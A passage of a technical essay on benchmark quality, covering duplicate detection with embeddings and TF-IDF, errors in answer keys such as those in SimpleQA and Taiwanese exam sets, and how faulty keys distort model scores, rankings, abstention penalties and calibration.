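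The second step compares what the questions mean. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a text, and training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction:

cos(A, B) = (A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + …) / (|A| × |B|)

Here |A| is the length of A, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Two lists that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0.

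Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the question about Turbo has the embedding (2, 2, 1) and the one about Motavita has (2, 1, 2). The products of their matching numbers add up to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, and each embedding has length 3, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or 0.89. If a question about an astronomer has the embedding (−1, 2, 2), its similarity to the Turbo question is 4/9, or 0.44. Haas and colleagues used Google's Gemini embeddings with a cutoff of 0.77, which would flag the first pair but not the second. Using the real embeddings, the researchers found the Colombian group and kept the question about Tipacoque.

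The third step compares words using TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). This method gives each word in a question a weight that rises with how often the word occurs there and falls with how many other questions contain it. A common version multiplies the word's count by log(N/n), where N is the total number of questions and n is the number that contain the word. The example below uses base-10 logarithms and invented counts for a collection of 1,000 questions, and ignores words such as "the" and "was".

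| Word | Questions containing it | Weight in the Turbo question | Weight in the Motavita question |
|---|---|---|---|
| year | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| founded | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| municipality | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Colombia | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Turbo | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Antioquia | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Motavita | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Boyacá | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The products add up to 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10, and each list has a length of √28, so the cosine similarity is 10/28, or 0.36. Haas and colleagues manually reviewed every case above 0.4, so they would not have reviewed this pair. The similarity is low because the place names, which have the largest weights, all differ.

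TF-IDF works better on small groups of questions that share unusual words. It found eight SimpleQA questions about the codes of India's Regional Transport Offices and seven that ask in which episode of *South Park* something happens. Words in a template get less weight the more often a writer reuses it. In a set of 4,326 questions, a word that appears in eight has a weight of 2.7, while one that appears in 119 has a weight of 1.6.

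The two cutoffs are on different scales, so 0.77 is not a stricter standard than 0.4. Rebalancing the topics and answer types was a separate, later step.

### Similar wording, different facts

Neither measure tests whether two questions have the same answer. For example, "In what year did construction of the Orrin Bridge begin?" and the same question ending in "end" have different answers. If "year" has a TF-IDF weight of 1 and every other informative word a weight of 2, their similarity is 13/17, or 0.76. With the same weights, the two paraphrases about the bridge's opening have a similarity of 0.34. A cutoff of 0.4 would therefore flag the questions with different answers and miss the paraphrases.

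Embeddings should do better on the paraphrases, but they may also place the "begin" and "end" questions close together, because both are about the same bridge and project.

Someone has to read the pairs that a program flags as possible duplicates, so the program must keep the list short. SimpleQA's 4,326 questions form more than nine million pairs. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) kept its list short by having annotators read only questions with similar reference answers and decide which were paraphrases. Two annotators agreed on 93% of a sample of 100.

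Comparing answers can find duplicate questions that share few words. In one pair from the study, the first question asks for the North Sea island where St Aidan and St Cuthbert both lived, and the second asks for the island where Aidan founded a monastery and whose name a 1970s folk-rock band also used. The answer to both is Lindisfarne. But comparing answers won't find questions built on the same template, because their answers differ, so a benchmark's makers also need to search for similar wording.

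Comparing question texts without their options can also remove separate items as duplicates. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) measured similarity with edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. It treated two multiple-choice questions as duplicates if either the question text alone or the text with its options scored above 90 out of 100. By this rule, many exam years had more than 30% duplicates. The rule is risky if examiners reuse a question's text with new options. Such reuse is common in Taiwan's national exams, the source of the questions in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In its sample of about 22,000 exam questions, keeping only one item for each question text would have discarded 128 separate items.

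### Does a cutoff remove too much?

Knowing when Turbo was founded doesn't reveal when Motavita was founded, and the questions about both dates may be clear and have true reference answers. A critic could fairly object that a similarity cutoff deletes sound questions because they resemble others, and that a smaller benchmark gives a less precise score.

Keeping only one of the 119 questions in the Colombian group loses very little precision. With a correlation of 0.3, it gives the benchmark an effective size of 4,208. The makers could instead keep all 119 and give the group less weight, but the best possible weighting would raise the effective size only to about 4,210. Counting all 119 equally would lower it to 2,192.

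The objection is stronger against the first step, because two questions may link to the same long page, such as a list of award winners, and still have nearly independent results. If all 1,662 questions removed in the three steps had been independent of the rest, removing them would have made the confidence interval about 27% wider with no benefit. Haas and colleagues report that the 0.77 cutoff works well, but they don't report how many sound, distinct questions it removed.

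Before deleting anything, a benchmark's makers can compute the correlation within each group from several models' responses, then delete or down-weight only the groups where it is high. They can also have someone read a random sample of the removed questions. If they prefer to keep everything, they can report the number of groups alongside the number of questions and use standard errors that account for the groups, as Miller recommends. This gives a realistic margin of error, but 119 questions about one country's towns would still weight the score towards that subject.

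### Using duplicates to test the key

Checking whether duplicates have the same answer before deleting them can reveal errors. If the key gives different answers to the same question, at least one answer is wrong or the question is faulty.

Huang and colleagues used this to check OpenTWBench's exam questions, which come with official answers. Of the 629,343 questions they extracted from 15 years of exam papers, 265,736 were reprints of earlier ones. They found the reprints with a program that compared each question's text and sorted options, so questions still matched if the examiners had rearranged the options. The program found 31,312 groups of identical questions.

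The researchers compared the text of the answers, not their letters, because of an earlier mistake with another Taiwanese benchmark, TMMLU+. There they first compared letters and found 322 apparent conflicts. Examiners had often reprinted a question with its options in a different order, so the same answer could be B one year and D another. When the researchers compared the text, one conflict remained, a chemistry question whose answer was 5 in one copy and 7 in the other.

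In their own 31,312 groups, comparing the text flagged 27 conflicts, and the researchers looked into each one.

| Cause of the apparent conflict | Groups |
|---|---|
| The question depended on a picture that the text left out | 14 |
| The answers differed only in spacing or punctuation | 9 |
| The examiners had rewritten the options | 1 |
| The question depended on a case description printed elsewhere | 1 |
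| The official answers really disagreed | 2 |

One of the two real conflicts is over what share of a ship's cargo should go in the lower hold if the ship has two cargo levels. The official answer was one third in one year and two thirds in another. The other conflict is over what kind of signal a magnetic pulse sensor produces, and the answers were a sine wave and a square wave.

The two conflicts in 31,312 groups give a minimum number of wrong answers, as the researchers point out. The examiners may have copied an answer along with its question, and a mistake copied this way would appear in both years without causing a conflict.

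Copying also makes agreement between benchmarks weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because both answers may come from the same person. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that mistakes in GSM8K and other sources reappeared unchanged in later benchmarks, sometimes in many generated versions of one item.

The same test could be run on paraphrased questions in a benchmark like SimpleQA. It would have to be run before duplicates are removed, because afterwards there would be no pairs left to compare. The search for paraphrases would also have to match similar questions instead of similar answers, or it would miss the pairs whose answers conflict.

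### Test questions that repeat training questions

Some benchmarks come with a training set, and a test question may repeat a training question. A model trained on that set can then answer correctly from memory, even if the test set itself contains no duplicates.

Lewis and colleagues checked 1,000 test questions from each of three benchmarks, including Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Between 27.5% and 33.6% had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words.

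T5-11B, a closed-book model trained on Natural Questions, answered 77.2% of the repeated questions correctly, but only 9.4% of the questions whose answers did not appear in the training set. A simple program that copied the answer to the most similar training question scored 26.7%, slightly higher than the 26.5% scored by BART, a smaller closed-book model.

Questions with new answers may also be harder because those answers tend to be less common, since common answers such as countries are more likely to appear in both sets. But the copying program can't answer any question with a new answer, so its score shows how well a system can do by repetition alone.

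Benchmark developers can search the training set for each test question and remove any matches from one of the two sets. Even exact copies can be missed. Huang and colleagues found that 136 of TMMLU+'s 20,160 test questions also appeared word for word in the parts of the dataset meant for training, tuning or example prompts. SimpleQA has no training set, so this search isn't possible. The nearest equivalent is to search a model's training data for copies of the benchmark, which usually only the model's developer can do.

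## How faults in the key change scores and rankings

A model loses a point to a fault in the key only if it would have earned that point with a correct key. The same faults can therefore distort a strong model's score more than a weak model's.

### Measured accuracy and its ceiling

Let *e* be the share of a benchmark's items that are faulty, *a* the model's accuracy on the sound items, and *m* the chance that its answer matches the key on a faulty item. The accuracy that the benchmark reports, *A*, is then:

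*A* = (1 − *e*)·*a* + *e*·*m*

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 30 of them with false reference answers, and a model answers 95% of the other 970 correctly but never matches a false answer. It earns 0.95 × 970 = 921.5 points on average, so its reported accuracy is 92.15%. Even a model that knew every fact would score only 97%. In general, the ceiling is 1 − *e*(1 − *m*), where *e* is the share of items with false reference answers and *m* is the rate at which the model matches those answers.

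The formula can be rearranged to give the loss directly:

*a* − *A* = *e*(*a* − *m*)

With 3% faulty items and *m* at zero, a model that is right on 40% of sound items loses 1.2 points, and one that is right on 95% loses 2.85. Both losses look small, but faulty items make up a much larger share of the stronger model's errors. Out of 1,000 items, the weaker model misses 612 and the stronger one about 79, and in each case 30 of the misses are on faulty items.

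This makes progress among high-scoring models hard to see. If a new version of the stronger model halves its real error rate, from 5% to 2.5%, its reported error rate falls by less than a third, from 7.85% to 5.4%.

The value of *m* depends on the kind of fault. If a trainer mistyped a year, hardly any model will give the same wrong year, so *m* is close to zero. If the false answer comes from a popular web page, many models will have learned it and *m* may be high. For an ambiguous question with two natural readings, *m* could be around 0.5 for a model that knows both answers. Most of the faults that OpenAI found in SimpleQA were ambiguous questions and conflicting sources. With *m* at 0.5, a 3% fault rate would lower the stronger model's score by only 1.35 points and raise the weaker model's by 0.3.

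A model that has memorised the benchmark's answers has an *m* close to 1, because it repeats the false ones too. It can therefore score above the ceiling for a model that has not memorised them. An auditor who has found 30 false keys can use them to test for leaks. A model that matches most of them without search has probably either seen the answers or learned from the pages that misled the question writers.

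### How a difficulty filter collects wrong keys

Adversarial selection keeps nearly all the wrong keys, because a wrong key makes a model appear to fail, but it discards many of the sound items. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect is known, shows how far the share of wrong keys rises:

P(wrong key | miss) = *e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)]

To find the share of a model's misses that are due to wrong keys, divide the share of all items it misses because of the key by the share it misses for any reason. If 3% of the keys are wrong, the model never matches them, and it correctly answers 60% of the items with correct keys, then wrong keys account for 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.4), or 7.2%, of its misses. The table repeats the calculation for other models.

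| Accuracy on sound items | Reported accuracy | Share of missed items with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| 60% | 58.2% | 7.2% |
| 80% | 77.6% | 13.4% |
| 95% | 92.2% | 38.2% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 75.6% |

Filtering with a model from the last row would produce a benchmark in which three out of four keys are wrong, compared with 3% in the original set. Filtering with a better model leaves a larger share of wrong keys unless someone checks the keys again afterwards.

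Using several models has a similar effect. Suppose the makers keep only the items that all three of their models miss, and each model answers 60% of sound items correctly. If the models' misses were independent, only 6.4% of sound items would pass, and a third of the surviving keys would be wrong. In practice, models tend to miss the same obscure questions, so the share of wrong keys is between 7% and 33%.

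This partly explains the high fault rates in Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers used this kind of filter. If question writers got 10% of their answers wrong and the models could solve 60% of the sound questions, about 22% of the keys left after the filter would be wrong. These inputs are invented, but the result falls within the 15% to 29% range that audits found.

The order of filtering and checking also matters. For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues first kept only questions that none of five open-weight models answered correctly. At that stage, an answer counted as correct if it matched one from Gemini 2.5 Pro with search, so the filter favoured questions that Gemini had got wrong. Human annotators then checked the remaining questions. This order is sensible because the filter concentrates the suspicious questions, so annotators find more errors per hour.

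Haas and colleagues applied the last filter for SimpleQA Verified after the checks, which could in principle concentrate any errors that the checks had missed. But it removed only 73 of 1,073 items, the ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered correctly. If 30 wrong keys had survived until then and the filter had removed none of them, their share would have risen from 2.8% to 3.0%.

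### Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at each stage

Haas and colleagues published Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1-score after each step of their cleaning. The model attempted nearly every question, so its F1-score is almost the same as its accuracy. The scores can therefore be used to estimate how often the model had been marked correct on the items removed at each step. For example, it scored 54.0% on 1,218 items, or about 658 correct answers, and 56.1% on 1,117 items, or about 627, so it had been marked correct on roughly 31 of the 101 items removed in between.

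| Step | Items left | F1-score afterwards | Removed items marked correct (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 | |
| Remove repeated questions (three steps) | 2,664 | 54.4 | 56% |
| Remove items whose publishers restrict crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 | 53% |
| Balance topics and answer types | 1,218 | 54.0 | 57% |
| Reconcile sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 | 31% |
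| Reconcile sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 | 46% |
| Add tolerance ranges | 1,073 | 58.4 | |
| Remove the easiest items | 1,000 | 55.6 | 97% |

Removing 1,662 repeated questions lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 0.7 points. Repetition mostly makes a score less precise, by reducing the effective sample size. It changes the score itself only if the model does unusually well or badly on the repeated questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro evidently did about as well on them as on the rest. A model that was especially good at the repeated questions, such as those about Colombian founding dates, would have lost more.

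The repairs to the key had a much clearer effect. Together, source reconciliation and tolerance ranges raised the score by 4.4 points, from 54.0 to 58.4. The model had been marked correct on only 31% of the non-numeric items that the researchers removed for conflicting sources, far below its average. This 31% is also a rough estimate of *m*. The true value could be somewhat higher, because Haas and colleagues also corrected some of the remaining answers, which may account for part of the increase. The worst-case assumption that a model never matches a faulty key therefore looks too pessimistic for this kind of fault.

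The tolerance ranges account for 1.9 of the 4.4 points, or about 20 responses that the grader changed from incorrect to correct. That is a lot for a benchmark with about 200 numeric items. Wide ranges can also accept wrong answers, so some of the gain may not be a correction.

The final step brought Gemini 2.5 Pro's score back down by 2.8 points. Haas and colleagues wanted to leave future models room to improve, so they removed items that three older models had all solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered about 97% of these correctly. Removing them is not evidence about the quality of the key, and it does little to help compare strong models, since they would all earn those points anyway. It only widens the gaps between their scores slightly. A lead of 10 correct answers is worth 0.93 points on 1,073 items and 1 point on 1,000.

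The final score of 55.6 is almost identical to the original 55.1 because the repairs to SimpleQA and the harder selection of questions pushed the score in opposite directions. The similarity therefore doesn't show that the faults made no difference.

### Which models gained and lost

Haas and colleagues ran 13 models on both benchmarks with the same grader. On average the models scored 0.3 points lower on SimpleQA Verified, but four models' scores changed by a statistically significant amount. The table lists those four, the leading model, and DeepSeek R1, which swapped ranks with another model.

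| Model | F1-score, SimpleQA | F1-score, SimpleQA Verified | Change | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 55.6 | +0.5 | No |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 34.9 | −3.5 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.3 | 28.3 | −4.0 | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31.9 | 33.3 | +1.4 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.1 | 18.7 | −4.4 | Yes |
| o4-mini | 20.5 | 23.4 | +2.9 | Yes |

The top five models kept their places. Lower down, DeepSeek R1 overtook Claude Opus 4, going from 0.4 points behind to 5 points ahead, and o4-mini overtook Claude Sonnet 4. With 13 models and a 5% threshold, chance would produce less than one significant result on average, so the four significant results are unlikely to be a coincidence.

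The most likely reason for the losses is that, when the researchers reduced the set, they preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. Many questions therefore stayed in the benchmark partly because GPT-4o had failed them, so its score was bound to fall. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 come from the same company as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and probably share many of its gaps. The pattern is weaker for Google's models, as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the successor to Gemini 2.0 Flash, lost only 1.4 points, which is not significant.

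Cheng and colleagues tried to avoid this bias in FACTS Parametric by using open-weight models for the filter, because the models they planned to test were proprietary. This shifts the bias to the five open-weight models and related models, so comparing proprietary and open-weight models on that benchmark would probably be unfair to the open-weight ones.

The mix of questions may also matter, because the share of answers that are dates fell from 32.8% to 22%. This would lower the scores of models that are relatively good at dates and raise the scores of those that are relatively bad at them, which might explain the rise for o4-mini.

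These changes are small compared with those caused by the choice of metric. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified. It ranks seventh by F1-score, but second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, by the share of attempted questions it answered correctly (54.1%).

### Do errors in the key cancel out?

A common defence of imperfect benchmarks is that every model faces the same faulty items. The scores may all be too low, but the comparison between models is still fair. The accuracy formula shows when this is true. For two models, the difference in reported accuracy is:

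*A*₁ − *A*₂ = (1 − *e*)(*a*₁ − *a*₂) + *e*(*m*₁ − *m*₂)

If both models match the faulty keys equally often, the second term is zero. The order of the models stays the same, and the gap between them shrinks by 3% of its size if 3% of the items are faulty. The defence therefore depends on *m* being the same for all models.

The best-known evidence that rankings can stay stable when the answer key changes comes from TREC, a series of evaluations of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Assessors decide which documents are relevant to a search topic, and their judgments serve as the answer key. For *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (1998), Ellen Voorhees had several assessors judge the same topics. Two assessors typically agreed on fewer than half of the documents that either had marked relevant. When Voorhees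 scored the systems with different assessors' judgments, the scores changed but the order of the systems hardly did. Voorhees and Dawn Tice later found similar stability when assessors judged short answers to factual questions.

In the audit by Zhai and colleagues, repairs to Humanity's Last Exam raised seven models' scores by about 8 to 12 points without reversing the order of any two.

Two other results seem to contradict the defence. Truong and colleagues cite a study by Northcutt and colleagues (2021), which found label errors throughout ten popular test sets and concluded that even a small share of them can substantially distort rankings. Most of the sets tested the classification of images, text or sounds, where a model picks one label from a fixed list. In one of the study's examples, a small image classifier overtook a larger one, but only once the share of originally mislabelled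 images had risen by 6%. The study is therefore better evidence that rankings are sensitive to label errors than that the published rankings were wrong.

Vendrow and colleagues revised GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in 2025 and judged about 5% of its questions invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the revision and second from the top after it.

GSM8K is not a factual benchmark, but its faults show how *m* can differ between models. Truong and colleagues found that many of its keys treat processes such as depreciation or percentage growth as if they were linear. On these items, a model scores better if it makes the same simplification as the question writer than if it calculates the compounding correctly. They found a clearer case in AIR-Bench, a test of how models handle harmful requests, where one prompt uses "bird" as slang for a woman. Models that misunderstood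 the word and wrote about actual birds scored better.

A few faulty items can change the order of two models. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 factual items, and the key is false for 30 of them. Model P answers 95% of the 970 sound items correctly and never matches a false key. Model Q answers only 94% of the sound items correctly, but it also matches 12 of the false keys because it learned those answers from the same web pages the question writers used. Q therefore ranks above P.

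| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Sound items marked correct | 922 | 912 |
| Faulty items marked correct | 0 | 12 |
| Reported accuracy | 92.2% | 92.4% |

Model Q ranks higher although it knows fewer facts. In general, the better model falls behind if its real lead is smaller than *e*(*m*₂ − *m*₁) / (1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of questions with a faulty key, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the scores of the better model and its rival on those questions. If *m*₂ is 0.4 higher than *m*₁, a 3% fault rate can reverse leads of up to 1.2 points, and a 15% fault rate can reverse leads of up to 7 points.

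These findings are probably consistent. The ranking is safe when systems are far apart and the disagreements have nothing to do with how any of them works, as with the TREC assessors. But most leading models solve nearly all of GSM8K, so their real differences are small, and faults in 5% of the questions can be enough to reorder them.

Sampling error also affects the gap between two models' scores. If each model is right about half the time on 1,000 items and their results are independent, the 95% margin on the difference is about 4.4 points, which is more than a 3% fault rate could shift the gap. For two models at 95%, the margin is only 1.9 points, so faults in the key can shift the gap more than chance does. Adding questions produced by the same process reduces sampling error but not the bias from faults.

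### What wrong keys do to abstention and calibration

Wrong keys distort scores more when the scoring penalises wrong answers. Suppose a model knows half the facts in a 1,000-item benchmark and behaves ideally, answering those questions correctly and declining the rest. If 30 keys are wrong and the model knows the true answers to half of those questions, the grader marks 485 responses correct, 15 incorrect and 500 not attempted.

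| Score | With a perfect key | With 30 false keys |
|---|---|---|
| Overall correct | 50% | 48.5% |
| Correct given attempted | 100% | 97% |
| One point per correct answer, minus one per wrong answer | 50% | 47% |
| One point per correct answer, minus nine per wrong answer | 50% | 35% |

The last row uses the strict penalty that OpenAI proposed for SimpleQA. A false key then lowers a model's score by ten points instead of one, because the model loses the point it deserved and receives a penalty of nine. Fifteen false keys reduce a score of 50% to 35%.

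The share of correct answers among those attempted has a similar weakness, because a cautious model approaches the ceiling early. The model in the example knows only half the facts, but the 3% of its attempts marked wrong are all due to errors in the key, so this measure would not show any improvement in its judgment about when to answer. A model also needs to be right on 92.8% of its attempts, rather than 90%, to avoid a negative score under the strict penalty, since 0.97 × 92.8% is 90%.

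A penalty for wrong answers is still a good idea, but the stricter the penalty, the more accurate the key has to be.

False keys also make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. When such a model is 99% sure of its answers, it is right 99 times out of 100. With 3% false keys, the grader marks only 96 of the 100 correct, so the model seems to make four times as many errors as it does. The gap is *e*(*a* − *m*), as before, so it is largest for the answers the model is surest of. At 40% confidence, the model would seem off by only 1.2 points.

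If a developer trained the model to match these results, the model would learn to understate its confidence in facts it knows. The developer can reduce this risk by checking the confident answers that the grader marked wrong. In the example, faults in the key cause about three quarters of the model's misses at 99% confidence, so a short review of those misses would find many of the faults. At 40% confidence, they cause only about one miss in twenty, so a short review would find few.

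### How close current scores are to the limit

A benchmark can be considered near its noise floor when faults in the answer key cause half of a model's misses. If the model never matches the faulty answers, this happens when its total error rate is twice the fault rate *e*, so its reported accuracy is 1 − 2*e*. For a key with 3% faults, that is 94%.

No published closed-book score on SimpleQA Verified is close to that. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Haas and colleagues had measured 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so separate runs of the same model can differ by nearly a point. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares several newer models.

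| Model | SimpleQA Verified | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.6% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.9% | 84.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.2% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.3% | 76.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 38.1% | 75.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.9% | 75.9% |

If 3% of the keys in SimpleQA Verified are faulty, they cause at most about an eighth of Gemini 3.1 Pro's misses. The true fault rate is unknown. Reconciling sources should have lowered it, but favoring hard items will have raised it again.

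Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of almost 18 points over DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SimpleQA Verified is far too large for faults in the key to explain. On Chinese SimpleQA, the lead is 1.5 points. The benchmark has about 3,000 items, so the margin of error from sampling alone is about 1.8 points, and a few dozen faulty keys that favoured one model could reverse the lead. The two models are best treated as tied there, as are Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on both benchmarks.

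At this level, test settings matter more than the key. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.0% on SimpleQA Verified when it answered without reasoning first and 57.9% at its highest reasoning effort. How often a model guesses also affects its score. Some of the gap between Gemini and Claude in the table could come from Claude declining to answer rather than lacking knowledge, since Epoch AI found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the questions when it was not told to guess.

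The top scores on other closed-book tests are similar. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% (±1.8 points) of FACTS Parametric questions correctly, and the next model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63.2%. On AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79%.

That test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of responses not marked correct that are wrong answers rather than partial answers or refusals. The lowest rate is 4%, from Gemini 4 Carbon. At that rate, a model that answered half of all questions correctly would give wrong answers to only 2% of all questions. This limits how many false answers the key could contain to questions that the model could answer correctly, because the grader would have marked those responses wrong and the rate would be higher. The limit doesn't cover questions that the model declined, or false answers that it shares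 with the key.

Humanity's Last Exam is much closer to its error floor because its fault rate is higher. Kimi K2.6 with tools had the best score in DeepSeek's comparison, 54.0%. The benchmark's developers estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of its answers, which could account for up to a third of the model's misses. The repairs by Zhai and colleagues imply a fault rate of about 26%, which could account for more than half. A further gain of a few points on the original version would be hard to interpret.

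Scores near 100% can still be informative if the benchmark's makers check the key thoroughly enough. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks such as counting objects in a picture, and the best five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. With a 3% fault rate, the key would account for most of their misses. But the researchers had audited the tasks in groups of closely related prompts and thrown out 115 of 251 groups for unclear prompts, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. Claude Fable 5.2 then reviewed the responses marked wrong and flagged only 3% of them as possibly right, or about 0.3% of all responses. If those were spread evenly across models, they would make up roughly a tenth of the best models' misses.

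This kind of review is feasible for SimpleQA Verified too. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed about 244 of its 1,000 questions, and a person can check most such facts in a few minutes each. But if the makers corrected only the keys that one model had missed, that model would gain points on every correction and keep the points it got for matching false keys. A fairer review would cover the items missed by any of several models from different companies, and a random sample of the items they all got right.
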